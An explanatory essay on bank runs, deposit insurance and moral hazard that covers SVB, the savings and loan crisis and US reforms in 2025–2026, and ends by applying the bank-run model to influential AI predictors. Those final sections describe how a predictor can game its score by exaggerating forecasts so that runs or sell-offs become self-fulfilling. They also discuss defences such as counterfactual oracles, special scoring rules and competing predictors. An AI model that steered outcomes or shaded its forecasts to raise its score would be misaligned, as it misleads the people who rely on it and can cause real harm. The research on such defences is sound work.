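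But the losses after the failure do not prove that the bank would have failed without a run. In the invented example, the run turns a surplus of 5 into a deficit of 1. SVB's bonds would have paid in full if it had held them to maturity. It could have afforded to do so only if enough customers had kept accepting low interest for years, and many were already spending their deposits or moving them elsewhere.

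The best evidence that expectations mattered comes from banks that did not have runs. Hundreds of banks had larger losses than SVB, and nearly all of them survived. Cipriani and colleagues found that the 22 banks with runs tended to have weak fundamentals, but that many equally weak banks had no run. Banks with publicly traded shares were more likely to suffer a run. Depositors can all see a falling share price at the same time, so it could have served as a signal to withdraw their money.

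These comparisons measure a bank's fundamentals by its losses, but its funding arguably matters too. Only 1% of banks relied more on uninsured deposits than SVB did, and fewer still combined that with heavy losses. SVB may therefore have been the weakest large bank, and its depositors may have been right to run. This explanation works quite well for SVB but is less convincing for the other 21 banks, most of which stayed open after borrowing the cash they needed.

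Both losses and panic therefore seem to have contributed to the runs. Higher interest rates had left many banks weak enough for a run to ruin them, and depositors' expectations of one another helped determine which of those banks had runs and when. SVB was probably so weak that some other news would have brought it down within months. Signature and First Republic would have had a better chance of surviving if SVB's customers had not run first. These runs differed from the false alarms before 1934, which sound banks usually survived, because these banks were weaker and depositors could withdraw half the money before anyone had time to inspect the books.

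### Uninsured deposits since 2023

The uninsured share of deposits has hardly fallen since its 2021 peak. The FDIC reported that uninsured deposits grew by $88.6 billion, or 1.1%, in the third quarter of 2025, which implies a total of about $8.1 trillion. It put total domestic deposits at $18.1 trillion that quarter, so roughly 45% were uninsured. Because the FDIC rounds the growth rate, the true share could be between 43% and 47%. Total deposits were still growing in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FDIC.

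Interest rates have also risen again. The yield on ten-year government bonds rose from 4.44% at the end of June 2026 to 5.29% at the end of September. EconoTimes' *Higher 10-Year Treasury Yield Leaves U.S. Banks With $486 Billion in Unrealized* (2026) reports that banks' paper losses on securities grew from $327 billion to $486 billion over those three months. They had been $684 billion in the third quarter of 2023. These figures leave out loans, so they are not comparable with the $2.2 trillion that Jiang and colleagues estimated.

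Bank of America accounted for more than $109 billion of the latest losses. It is also one of the giant banks where uninsured depositors tend to move their money when frightened.

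## What the guarantee costs and how far to extend it

Congress could end runs by uninsured depositors if it insured every deposit in full. The usual objection is moral hazard. A bank's owners keep the profits when a risky investment succeeds, the insurer bears most of the losses when it fails, and depositors who know their money is safe have no reason to oppose the risk.

### A gamble at the insurer's expense

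Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and insured deposits of 95. It can invest safely or put everything into a gamble that is equally likely to leave it with 120 or 70.

| | Safe investment | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 100 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| Depositors get | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Owners get | 5 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

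The gamble is a bad investment because it turns 100 into 95 on average. But the owners gain 7.5 by taking it, and the insurer loses 12.5.

Uninsured depositors who knew about the gamble would not accept these terms. They would get only 70 if it failed, so they would want 120 if it succeeded, which would leave nothing for the owners. This protection works only if depositors can see what the bank is doing and withdraw their money in time, and insurance removes their reason to check.

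The temptation to gamble is greatest at a bank that is already insolvent. If bad loans have reduced its assets to 90 against deposits of 95, the owners get nothing by playing safe. A gamble equally likely to leave assets of 110 or 60 gives them 7.5 on average and raises the insurer's expected cost from 5 to 17.5. Economists call this gambling for resurrection.

Owners may still have a reason to be careful, since a failed bank earns no future profits. In the first example, playing safe is better for them if they expect future profits worth more than 15. The economist Michael Keeley argued in 1990 that growing competition had made American bank licences less valuable and so encouraged risk-taking. That would help explain why insured banks had so few problems in the 1950s, when the law limited competition, and many more in the 1980s.

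### Insured banks in the farm states

Eight states passed deposit insurance laws between 1907 and 1917, most of them in a band of farm states from North Dakota to Texas. The insurance funds relied on small levies on member banks and had no state guarantee. National banks could not join, so insured and uninsured banks competed in the same towns. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016) used this arrangement in *Stealing Deposits* to measure the effects of insurance.

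They collected accounts from 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks for the years 1900 to 1920, in insured states and their uninsured neighbours. For individual insured banks, they relied on Kansas, Nebraska and South Dakota, because the other insured states did not publish accounts for the whole period. They estimate that insurance raised deposits at insured banks by about 31% and loans by about 25%, compared with what would have happened without it. Some of the deposits came from national banks in the insured states, which lost about 14% of theirs.

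An accidental delay in two states makes it more likely that insurance caused the shift. Nebraska and South Dakota passed insurance laws in 1909 that had no effect until further laws activated them, in 1911 and 1916. Deposits at state banks jumped when the insurance started, not when the first laws passed.

Crop prices then nearly doubled during the First World War. Between 1914 and 1919, deposits grew by 139% in the four states that had adopted insurance early and by 90% in the uninsured states. Insured banks put more of their money into loans, held less cash and kept their capital close to the legal minimum. Deposits flowed fastest to insured banks in the counties that gained most from rising prices. According to Calomiris and Jaremski, depositors looked closely at the finances of uninsured banks and seem to have ignored those of insured ones. When prices fell in the early 1920s, the insured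 banking systems collapsed with especially heavy losses. None of the state funds was still operating by 1930.

This is probably the best evidence that deposit insurance leads banks to take more risk, because the insured and uninsured banks faced the same weather, crops and customers. It does not show that insurance caused the whole disaster, since uninsured banks had also lent heavily during the boom. A 2015 working paper by Aldunate compared three pairs of neighbouring states and found that insured banks attracted more deposits but did not take more risks or fail more often. Calomiris and Jaremski reply that Aldunate used fewer banks and looked at only one year before insurance and one year after.

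Nearly all the state funds' members also depended on farming in one region, so a single fall in crop prices could ruin many of them together. Federal insurance largely avoids this weakness by spreading the risk across the country, but each bank's owners still face the same temptation.

### The savings and loan crisis

The most expensive American example came half a century later. Savings and loan associations took short-term deposits and lent them out as fixed-rate mortgages lasting up to 30 years. When interest rates soared after 1979, the associations had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. By the early 1980s, much of the industry would have been insolvent if its accounts had used market prices.

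Insured depositors had little reason to leave insolvent savings and loan associations, and the associations' federal insurer, which was separate from the FDIC, did not have the money to close them all. Regulators instead cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% to 3%. Congress had raised the insurance cap to $100,000 in 1980, and in 1982 it let the associations make more commercial loans. An insolvent association could now offer high interest, attract insured deposits from across the country and lend the money to property developers. Many did, especially in Texas, where the property market collapsed with the price of oil.

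Timothy Curry and Lynn Shibut of the FDIC counted 1,043 savings and loan associations that failed between 1986 and 1995, with combined assets of more than $500 billion. They estimated the cost at about $153 billion, of which taxpayers paid $124 billion. The associations' insurer was insolvent by 1987, and Congress abolished it in 1989.

Gambling by owners accounts for only part of this cost. The first losses came from rising interest rates, and federal rules had long steered the associations towards fixed-rate mortgages. Some of the later losses came from fraud, or from ordinary loans in places where the economy then slumped. But insurance made it possible to delay dealing with the losses. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1991 that delays in closing insolvent associations had roughly doubled the eventual cost. Uninsured depositors would have forced many of these closures years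 earlier, though they would probably have run on some sound associations too.

### Comparing countries

In 2002, Asli Demirgüç-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache tested the argument with data on 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. After allowing for economic conditions, they found that a banking crisis was more likely in a given year if a country had explicit deposit insurance, especially where coverage was generous, the government had freed interest rates and legal institutions were weak.

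A country may adopt insurance because its banks are already in trouble, which would make insurance look more dangerous than it is. Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache tried to correct for this, but Calomiris and Jaremski point out that such corrections may not be enough, so they studied neighbouring banks instead.

Later work on the global financial crisis found that banks in countries with more generous deposit insurance took more risk in the years before the crisis, but that insurance helped to stabilise them during it (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu 2014, as summarised in Agarwal 2024, *Optimal deposit insurance in a macroeconomic model with runs*). A study therefore has to cover both calm years and a panic to avoid understating or overstating the value of insurance.

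### A failing bank that replaced its deposits

Martin and colleagues show in more detail how insurance weakens the pressure from depositors, using a failed bank that had about $2 billion in assets, mostly home loans. About a year before the bank failed, its federal regulator publicly ordered it to deal with problems that included too little capital and poor management. The local press reported the order within days.

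Uninsured depositors paid attention to the bank's condition. In its last year, customers were 18 percentage points more likely to empty uninsured checking and savings accounts than insured ones, compared with 2.5 points in the calm year of 2006. Many of those with uninsured accounts withdrew far more than the uninsured part of their money.

But new customers replaced them. The bank took in nearly $400 million of insured deposits that year, about a third of its deposit base and roughly as much as it lost. About half arrived in the last 90 days, when public filings already showed that the bank had almost no capital left. Most of the new accounts belonged to credit unions and other banks, nearly all from out of state, that the bank reached through websites listing interest rates. The average new account opened with $186,909, below the $250,000 cap.

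These customers were professionals who could read a balance sheet and knew that the FDIC normally gives insured depositors their money by the Monday after a bank closes. The bank attracted them while paying about 0.69 percentage points above the national average, within the 0.75-point limit set by federal rules.

Martin and colleagues asked for records from ten failed banks, but only this one's were complete enough. To see whether it was typical, they looked at public and supervisory data on more than 2,000 other banks that faced similar regulatory action. Those banks also came to rely more on term deposits between $100,000 and $250,000. Interest rates were close to zero when the bank failed, so the limit on what weak banks can pay might work better when rates are higher.

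The study is better evidence of weak discipline than of gambling, because the bank had already cut back its home lending. The new deposits kept the bank open and shifted losses to the FDIC. About $150 million of uninsured money left checking and savings accounts in the bank's last year. If the bank's assets eventually covered 90% of its deposits, replacing that money with insured deposits would have cost the FDIC roughly $15 million.

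### Making owners bear the risk

Critics and defenders of deposit insurance usually agree that it prevents some runs and that it needs safeguards. They disagree mostly about how well the safeguards work.

An insurer can charge riskier banks more. In the first example, any charge above 7.5 for taking the gamble would persuade the owners to play safe. But the insurer has to know about the gamble beforehand, and a bank with only 5 of capital could not pay such a charge in advance.

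Congress ordered the FDIC to introduce risk-based premiums in 1991. For about ten years from 1996, the fund was full enough that more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, so safe and moderately risky banks often paid the same. Under the rates in force from 2023, banks paid between about 2.5 and 42 cents a year per $100 of assets less capital. Martin and colleagues report that the failures of 54 banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets between 2007 and 2014 cost the FDIC 18% of the banks' assets on average. At that loss rate, a 42-cent premium covers the expected cost only if the bank's chance of failing is below about 2.3% a year. The highest premium is therefore much too low for a bank in serious trouble, although charging such a bank the full expected cost might make it fail.

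Capital rules make the owners risk more of their own money. The table shows the same gamble at banks with different funding. In the last row, the bank has also borrowed 10 from investors whom it repays only after its depositors. These investors know about the gamble and charge for it.

| Funding of a bank with assets of 100 | Owners' payoff, safe | Owners' average payoff, gamble | Insurer's expected cost of the gamble |
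|---|---|---|---|
| 5 capital, 95 deposits | 5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 10 capital, 90 deposits | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 20 capital, 80 deposits | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 capital, 10 junior debt, 85 deposits | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

Removing the temptation here takes capital of 20 because the gamble is so extreme. For a milder gamble that ends with 108 or 90, capital of 8 is enough. An advantage of capital is that the insurer does not need to know which gamble the bank is considering. But losses that the bank has not admitted make its capital look larger than it is.

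Another reply is that insurance protects depositors, not owners. In the example, the owners already lose everything if the gamble fails, yet they still prefer it. They would play safe only if failure cost them more than an additional 15. Shareholders of national banks once faced this kind of penalty. If the bank failed, they could have to pay an additional amount up to the face value of their shares. Congress dropped the rule in the 1930s, soon after it introduced deposit insurance.

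No single safeguard is enough in the example. Capital seems the most dependable, and it makes the others work better because owners with more to lose need less supervision.

### Who receives the bad news

Before deposit insurance, people who heard a forecast that a bank would fail had both a reason and the power to act on it. At the failing bank that Martin and colleagues studied, accurate warnings were public for a year, but total deposits hardly fell.

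Once depositors stop watching their bank, someone else has to notice bad news and act on it. The insurer has the strongest reason to do so because it will pay if the bank fails. But another agency may have the power to close the bank, and its officials have reasons to wait, since a closure would embarrass them immediately and a weak bank might recover. In the savings and loan crisis, regulators knew about the losses for years before closing most of the insolvent associations.

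In 1991, Congress tried to make delay harder, and regulators must now generally close a bank within 90 days of its capital falling below 2% of its assets. If the accounts were accurate, the insurer would lose little, because a bank closed at that point would still own about as much as it owed. But the rule relies on reported capital, which falls too late. The average loss of 18% of assets implies that many banks were deeply insolvent by the time regulators acted, even allowing for the value that a closure destroys.

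Junior debt could provide an earlier warning. Investors who own it lose money before the insurer does, so they have a reason to study the bank. They also cannot withdraw on demand, so if they expect trouble, the price of the debt falls but no cash leaves the bank. A supervisor still has to respond to the price, and a mistaken forecast could make it harder for the bank to borrow again when the debt matures. But the bank would have months rather than hours to show the forecast was wrong.

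### Runs on money outside the banks

Bank deposit guarantees do not protect people who keep their cash elsewhere. In 2008, many companies and households kept theirs in uninsured money market funds, which bought short-term debt and promised to redeem each share for $1 on demand.

The Reserve Primary Fund had put a little over 1% of its money into debt issued by the investment bank Lehman Brothers. After Lehman failed on 15 September 2008, investors rushed to withdraw, and the next day the fund cut the value of a share to 97 cents. Investors took roughly $300 billion out of similar funds within the week. Those funds then stopped buying companies' short-term debt, which quickly hurt firms that needed to borrow for wages and supplies. Investors in the Reserve Primary Fund eventually recovered about 99 cents on the dollar.

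The Treasury announced a guarantee for money market funds on 19 September. It covered only what investors held that day, because bankers had warned that an open-ended guarantee would draw deposits out of banks. The withdrawals slowed, and the Treasury never paid a claim. It could stop the run only because it was willing to guarantee funds that had never been insured or charged for the risk.

Strict rules and premiums raise the cost of insured banking, which encourages firms to offer substitutes outside it. This weakens the case that a deposit guarantee is a complete cure for bank runs. More generous insurance could draw some of the money back into banks, where supervisors can watch it, but it would also increase the insurer's potential losses.

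### How much to insure

In May 2023, the FDIC set out three options for Congress: keeping a cap for everyone, possibly a higher one; insuring all deposits without limit; or giving business payment accounts much more coverage than other accounts. The FDIC preferred the third. Firms use payment accounts to pay wages and suppliers, so freezing them does unusual harm. Firms also choose these accounts mainly for convenience, which makes it harder for a reckless bank to attract them with high interest rates. The FDIC warned that banks and customers might find ways to pass off savings as payment accounts.

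Agarwal used a model of the American economy to look for the best amount of coverage. Banks in the model can put effort into managing risk, but outsiders cannot see whether they do. Occasionally, a random event leads alert depositors to run on banks whose risk management has failed. As coverage increases, the risk of failure first falls and then rises. More coverage prevents many failures in panics when there is little insurance, but when there is already a lot, its main effect is to make banks careless, so more of them fail in ordinary times.

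Agarwal compared an economy without insurance to one that insures 67% of deposits, the American average from 1984 to 2006.

| | No insurance | 67% of deposits insured |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that fail in a panic | 7.6% | 0.8% |
| Banks that fail in normal times | 0.16% | 0.19% |
| Output lost in the four years after a panic | 14.7% | 4.4% |
| Average cost of the guarantee, as a share of GDP | 0 | 0.32% |

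The benefits look much larger than the costs, but a panic occurs in this economy in only about one year in 25, while the costs arise every year. The best coverage is 58% of deposits, close to the actual level in 2008. The best coverage rises to 73% if 10% of depositors are alert instead of 5%. It rises to 78% if banks must hold capital of 10% instead of 8%, because owners with more at stake need less discipline from depositors.

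In late 2025, about 55% of American deposits were insured. Raising that to 73% would mean insuring roughly $3.3 trillion more. Phones and social media have probably made depositors more alert than they were in 2006, so Agarwal's results give some support to higher coverage, but they are a weak basis for choosing an exact figure. The bottom of the U depends on how much effort banks put into managing risk and how much that effort would fall with more insurance, and nobody can observe either. The model is also based on the share of deposits insured, while Congress has to decide whose deposits to insure.

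### More cover for business accounts

Senators Bill Hagerty and Angela Alsobrooks have pursued a version of the FDIC's preferred option through the Main Street Depositor Protection Act, which would raise the insurance cap for business accounts that pay no interest. American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try* reports that the proposed cap fell from $20 million to $10 million and then to a maximum of $5 million. The latest version, announced on 25 March (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026), would direct the FDIC to set the additional cover at between $250,000 and $5 million.

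A $5 million cap would fully protect the company in the earlier example, which has a $2.5 million monthly payroll. It would have protected Silicon Valley Bank's largest customers much less. Each had at least $49 million there, so even the maximum would have covered at most about a tenth of their money. The bill would therefore do more to keep small firms from running, or from moving to a giant bank in advance, than to stop a run led by very large depositors.

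Raising the cap would benefit some banks at the expense of others. Small and regional banks lose business customers to giant banks, which many people expect the government to rescue. The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA), the small banks' lobby, supported the $10 million version (ICBA, 2025) and has also backed the $5 million one. For ten years, both versions would exempt banks with up to $10 billion in assets from any resulting increase in premiums. According to American Banker, the largest banks opposed the earlier bill because they would have paid higher premiums without getting the higher cap. Some small banks also feared the eventual cost.

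Nobody knows exactly how much money the bill would insure, because banks do not report the relevant accounts separately, as the FDIC told Congress in a December 2025 letter. Several House members had already questioned whether the FDIC's data were good enough to legislate on, according to Orrick's *U.S. House financial services committee holds hearing on deposit insurance* (2025). American Banker's *Deposit insurance reform momentum slows in House* describes similar worries about the overall cost.

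The FDIC also explained in its letter that more coverage would lower the reserve ratio, which is the insurance fund as a percentage of the deposits it insures. If the fund held $1.40 for every $100 of insured deposits, a 10% increase in those deposits would reduce the ratio to about 1.27%, below the legal minimum of 1.35%. The FDIC would then have to raise premiums or take longer to rebuild the fund.

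A bill by Representative Andy Barr in the House package would instead bring back a version of the Transaction Account Guarantee, which gave checking accounts unlimited cover after the 2008 crisis. Some evidence suggests that the original worked. At the bank that Martin and colleagues studied, eligible accounts were nearly 10 percentage points less likely to empty in the months after the crisis, about the same effect as ordinary insurance had. Depositors apparently trusted an unfamiliar programme soon after it began. But a guarantee announced during a crisis can come too late, as it did at Continental Illinois. And if depositors come to expect one, banks get the benefit without paying for it.

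Congress had not raised the cap by early December 2026. ICBA (2026) lists the $5 million bill as pending in the Senate. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A way around the cap

Congress has made it easier to insure large deposits without changing the cap. A company with $5 million can deposit it at its local bank, which keeps $250,000 and places $250,000 at each of 19 other banks. Those banks send the local bank the same amount of their own customers' money. The company deals with one bank, the bank keeps $5 million in deposits, and the FDIC insures all of the company's money. Bankers call these reciprocal deposits. S&P Global notes that their use rose sharply after the bank failures of early 2023.

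Regulators count reciprocal deposits above a limit as brokered, and weak banks generally need permission to take brokered deposits. Until 2026, the limit was 20% of a bank's liabilities or $5 billion, whichever was less, according to IntraFi, which runs a network for exchanging reciprocal deposits.

The 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on 11 July 2026 without President Trump's signature, relaxed this limit. According to Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*, the new limit is 50% of a bank's first $1 billion in liabilities, 40% of the next $9 billion, and 30% of the rest up to about $96.3 billion.

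| Bank's liabilities | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $2.1 billion |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | $4.1 billion |
| $96.3 billion | $5 billion | $30 billion |

In August 2026, the FDIC approved a rule to carry out the change, with the same $30 billion maximum (ICBA, 2026). The rule took effect on 1 September, according to Davis Polk's *FDIC issues Interim Final Rule on reciprocal deposits*. The law also lets healthy banks with less than $10 billion in assets treat some custodial deposits as ordinary deposits, up to 20% of the bank's liabilities. Custodial deposits are those that one firm holds for many customers.

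Most of the law's advocates stood to benefit from it. *Community banks notch rare victory in housing package* (Williams, 2026) reports that small banks gain more room to compete for deposits from companies and local governments. *How the housing bill quietly helps out fintech, crypto* (Williams, 2026) describes technology firms as possibly the biggest winners from the custodial provision. Eugene Ludwig, a former federal bank regulator and a founder of the company that became IntraFi, argues in *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks* (2026) that two decades of evidence support both changes.

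Bautzer (2026) reports in *Shared deposit networks eye ‘$2 trillion’ extra capacity* that the networks see room for about $2 trillion in additional deposits but expect a gradual rise. The $2 trillion would be about a quarter of all uninsured deposits. An increase on this scale would greatly reduce the number of depositors with a reason to run. It would also leave fewer with a reason to watch their bank, a concern Bautzer (2026) raises in *Reciprocal deposit boom could swap convenience for moral hazard*.

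It is uncertain whether reciprocal deposits stay at a weak bank. IntraFi describes them as money from long-term customers. But at the failing bank that Martin and colleagues studied, brokered and placed term deposits were 55 percentage points more likely to leave in the final year than other term deposits. That category is broader than reciprocal deposits, and restrictions on weak banks may have forced some of the money out. The new law requires the FDIC to study how reciprocal deposits have performed since 2018, including in periods of stress, and to report by 11 January 2027.

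In June 2026, the FDIC also proposed cutting insurance premiums and reducing the planning that big banks must do for their own failure, citing the health of the insurance fund (Sanneh 2026, *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees*). The premium cut is hard to reconcile with a law that allows the fund's obligations to grow, since the best time to collect money for future failures is while few banks are failing.

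### Private insurance above the cap

Private insurers could cover large deposits without adding to the FDIC's obligations. Wack reported in September 2026 that a new consortium of community banks planned to do this, but that sceptics pointed to the spotty history of such efforts. Ohio's private deposit insurance fund collapsed in 1985, and Rhode Island's collapsed in 1991.

Private deposit insurance has fared better in Massachusetts, where a fund has insured savings banks' customers since 1934 and now covers deposits above the federal cap. The fund survived a wave of bank failures in New England in the early 1990s. Its members also have federal insurance and supervision, which Ohio's associations lacked.

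The consortium's member banks would have good reason to watch one another, because they would share the losses. They could also refuse to insure a reckless bank, or charge it more, without waiting for Congress. But cancelling a bank's cover may start a run, since it is a public forecast of trouble from an insurer that has seen the books. Like Ohio's fund, the consortium might also be unable to pay when its members got into trouble together.

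## Applying the lesson to influential AI predictors

A bank that expects a loan applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) used this example to introduce its title term for predictions that influence what they predict, and the paper started a new field of machine learning. Developers often notice this influence only as a loss of accuracy, and respond by retraining the model on newer data. If retraining stops changing the model, it has reached a fixed point, where its forecasts match the outcomes they help cause.

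*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that this happens whenever a model makes predictions about people. An AI predictor that many people consult could therefore do what the newspaper did in the earlier examples.

### Equal scores for a run and a calm day

The logarithmic score, a common way to grade forecasters, is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts have lower scores. Oesterheld and colleagues note that developers train large language models on essentially the same measure.

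Suppose an AI predictor can announce either a 99% or a 1% chance of a run on a sound bank, and depositors believe whatever it announces.

| Forecast of a run | No guarantee | Score | Believed guarantee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Run | −0.01 | No run | −4.61 |
| 1% | No run | −0.01 | No run | −0.01 |

Without deposit insurance, a predictor rewarded only for accuracy scores the same whether it forecasts a bank run and causes one or forecasts no run and none happens. Deposit insurance makes the forecast of a run badly wrong, without any change to the predictor.

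The table applies the bank-run model to AI and does not come from the research on performative prediction. But Perdomo and colleagues prove the general point behind it, that when a model does not affect outcomes, the best-scoring model is the one that predicts best in the ordinary sense, and it is also a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using a predictor only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. Deposit insurance can create that situation for a sound bank.

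### Steering towards predictable outcomes

In the newspaper example that Oesterheld and colleagues invented, forecasts of a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a bank run are all accurate once readers have reacted. The 10% and 90% forecasts tie with an average score of −0.33, and the 60% forecast scores −0.67. But a calculation with their formula gives a best-scoring forecast of about 97%, which leads to an actual chance of about 94% and an average score of −0.25. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes the run more certain, and a near-certain event is easier to score well on.

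A predictor that maximised this score would therefore be slightly dishonest and very harmful. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such dishonesty is typical, because under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

It is less clear that real AI predictors would behave this way. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a model trained on historical data has never influenced that data, so its training gives it no incentive either to account for its own influence or to ignore it. In their example, a model predicts that a share price will fall, and the prediction causes a sell-off. Every shareholder would prefer the price to rise, but anyone who believes the forecast does better by selling. They also warn against systems that look for highly predictable futures, since such futures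 are not generally good.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists other ways that steering could arise, including economic competition between predictors. If customers choose the forecaster with the best record, they may favour one whose forecasts cause the predicted events. These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't show that any AI predictor now in use steers events to improve its score.

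Matching forecasts to outcomes is easier than choosing good outcomes. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that an algorithm can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, even if people react abruptly, as depositors do at a tipping point. But the resulting forecasts can be nearly useless. Suppose the chance of a run always equals the newspaper's forecast. A forecast of 50% would then be perfectly calibrated, but so would a forecast of 0%, which would also tell depositors exactly what was going to happen and prevent the run.

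### Forecasts that nobody reads

One way to stop a predictor from steering is to reward it only for forecasts that nobody sees. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle" that works as follows:

1. The oracle writes its answer, and a random process occasionally hides it from everyone.
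2. If the answer is hidden, an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the oracle.
3. If people see the answer, the oracle gets no reward, whatever happens next.

The oracle is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer, so it does best to predict what would happen in that case, and it gains nothing by causing a run.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A company that would have earned 6 without a public forecast earned 7.8 if the public saw a forecast of 6. Under their formula, the accurate public forecast for this company would have been 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but stayed well above zero on published ones.

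For a sound bank that faces no other trouble, a counterfactual oracle would probably forecast a low chance of a run, which would be accurate and reassuring. But if a rumour had already raised the chance to 75%, the oracle would forecast 75%, and the newspaper's readers would respond by pushing the chance up to about 77%. Depositors would still have the same reason to join the run, even though the oracle has no incentive to cause it.

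The design is also inconvenient in practice, because somebody has to hide real forecasts and wait for the outcomes. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might then predict the effects of the second. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) avoids hiding real answers by having the system imagine, when it plans, that its answer is hidden. It also notes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A counterfactual oracle suits this purpose quite well because it describes what would happen if nobody heeded the warning.

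Hubinger and colleagues are more pessimistic. Even if nobody reads a model's forecast, the forecast may still take into account that other AI systems could predict it and act on it. They conclude that, to avoid this, the model would probably have to predict what would happen in a world with no powerful AI. They also consider asking models only about the past, which a forecast cannot affect. That might be useful for research, but not for warning a bank about the coming week.

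### Changing how the predictor is scored

Most work on scoring rules assumes that a forecast cannot affect the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether a better rule could keep forecasts honest without this assumption.

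For a yes-or-no question such as whether a bank will suffer a run, a scoring rule can keep an influential predictor's forecasts close to the truth if the penalty for an error grows exponentially with the probability of one of the two outcomes. With readers as sensitive as the newspaper's, keeping forecasts within five percentage points of the truth means punishing an error near 67% about 60 times as heavily as one near 50%. Keeping them within one point requires a ratio of about a billion. A model trained on such a rule could become inaccurate in the half of the scale where errors are punished lightly.

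The rule also gives a better score to the accurate forecast at one end of the scale. Oesterheld and colleagues see this as a possible drawback, but designers could use it to make the 10% forecast score better than the 90% one. The designers would have to know beforehand which outcome was better, just as a guarantor must. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make forecasts as accurate as one likes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) found a simpler set of rules that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits. These rules are also for yes-or-no questions.

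Another option is to train the predictor as if the outcome were fixed, so that it corrects its errors but isn't rewarded for influencing the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this can lead to honest forecasts. But the fixed point it reaches depends on where it starts, as with the newspaper that kept revising its forecast.

### Predictors in competition

Hudson's proposal is for a decision-maker who asks what would happen under each possible action. An example Hudson takes from Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm shows why one predictor is not enough. In banking terms, suppose a regulator can choose between plan A, which gives a bank a 50% chance of survival, and plan B, which gives it 25%. If the predictor is honest, the regulator chooses A, and the predictor's average logarithmic score is −0.69. If it falsely puts the chance under A at 20%, the regulator chooses B, and its average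 score rises to −0.56 because the outcome is easier to predict under B.

Hudson would use two predictors and score each by subtracting its rival's score from its own. Making the world more predictable then helps both equally, so neither gains. Suppose the regulator uses the more favourable forecast for each plan. If one predictor falsely forecasts 20% for plan A and the other honestly forecasts 50%, the regulator chooses A and the dishonest forecaster finishes 0.22 behind. Hudson proves that the regulator picks the best action whenever neither predictor can gain by changing its forecasts. He also proves that only zero-sum scoring rules of this kind can achieve this without building in a preference between outcomes.

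In a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, competition kept neural networks from learning to manipulate the decision-maker. It also reduced manipulation in networks that had already learned it. The proof assumes that the predictors have the same information. Hudson's simulation relaxed this assumption slightly by using different predictions from the same model, but that is still very different from two companies with different data.

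This approach fits a regulator much better than a crowd of depositors, because a regulator can compare two plans and choose one, while no single depositor can make everyone stay. If the forecasts are published, depositors who read that a run is 90% likely without a rescue may withdraw before the regulator has decided.

### Limiting the audience

A forecast cannot start a run if too few depositors see it. In Diamond's example, a run needs about 42% of the patient depositors. If a forecast reaches only 30% of them and nobody else reacts, its readers have no reason to withdraw. The arithmetic is the same as if the other 70% were insured.

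But whether a forecast can start a run depends on how much money its readers control, not on how many there are. At Silicon Valley Bank, the largest 0.5% of customers held 39% of deposits, so a private forecasting service with a few hundred wealthy clients might set off a run. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) treats access to an oracle as a potentially powerful resource and points out that limited computing power forces its operators to choose whom to serve. In a bank run, the people they chose would be able to withdraw their money before other depositors.

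Showing the forecast only to a bank supervisor seems safer, since a supervisor can respond by inspecting the bank. But if the forecast was right, uninsured customers would get no warning, as in New York's blackout of the 1930s.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest limiting an oracle's answers, for example to yes or no. That could stop it from writing a long manipulative message, but answering "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail can be enough to start a run. They acknowledge that this design is least suitable for questions where naming a possibility can make it likely.

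### A shortage that begins with a forecast

Hoarding is a test of the lesson outside banking. In a hypothetical town, 1,000 households each eat one bag of rice a week. The shops have 500 bags in stock and receive another 1,000 each week. A household that expects a shortage buys three bags instead of one.

| Households that buy three bags | Bags wanted | Bags available | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
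| None | 1,000 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 25% | 1,500 | 1,500 | 0 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| All | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,500 |

If an AI predictor forecasts a rice shortage and everyone believes it, shoppers empty the shelves. If it instead forecasts plenty, 500 bags remain at the end of the week. Either forecast turns out to be accurate, even though people eat the same amount of rice in both cases.

The town could remove the bad equilibrium by reserving one bag a week for each household. A family that waited would still be sure of its rice, so it would have no reason to buy three bags just because its neighbours might. The town could easily keep this promise, since 1,000 bags arrive every week. A limit of one bag per household would also work, but the shops would turn away families that really needed more, as a bank does when it closes its window.

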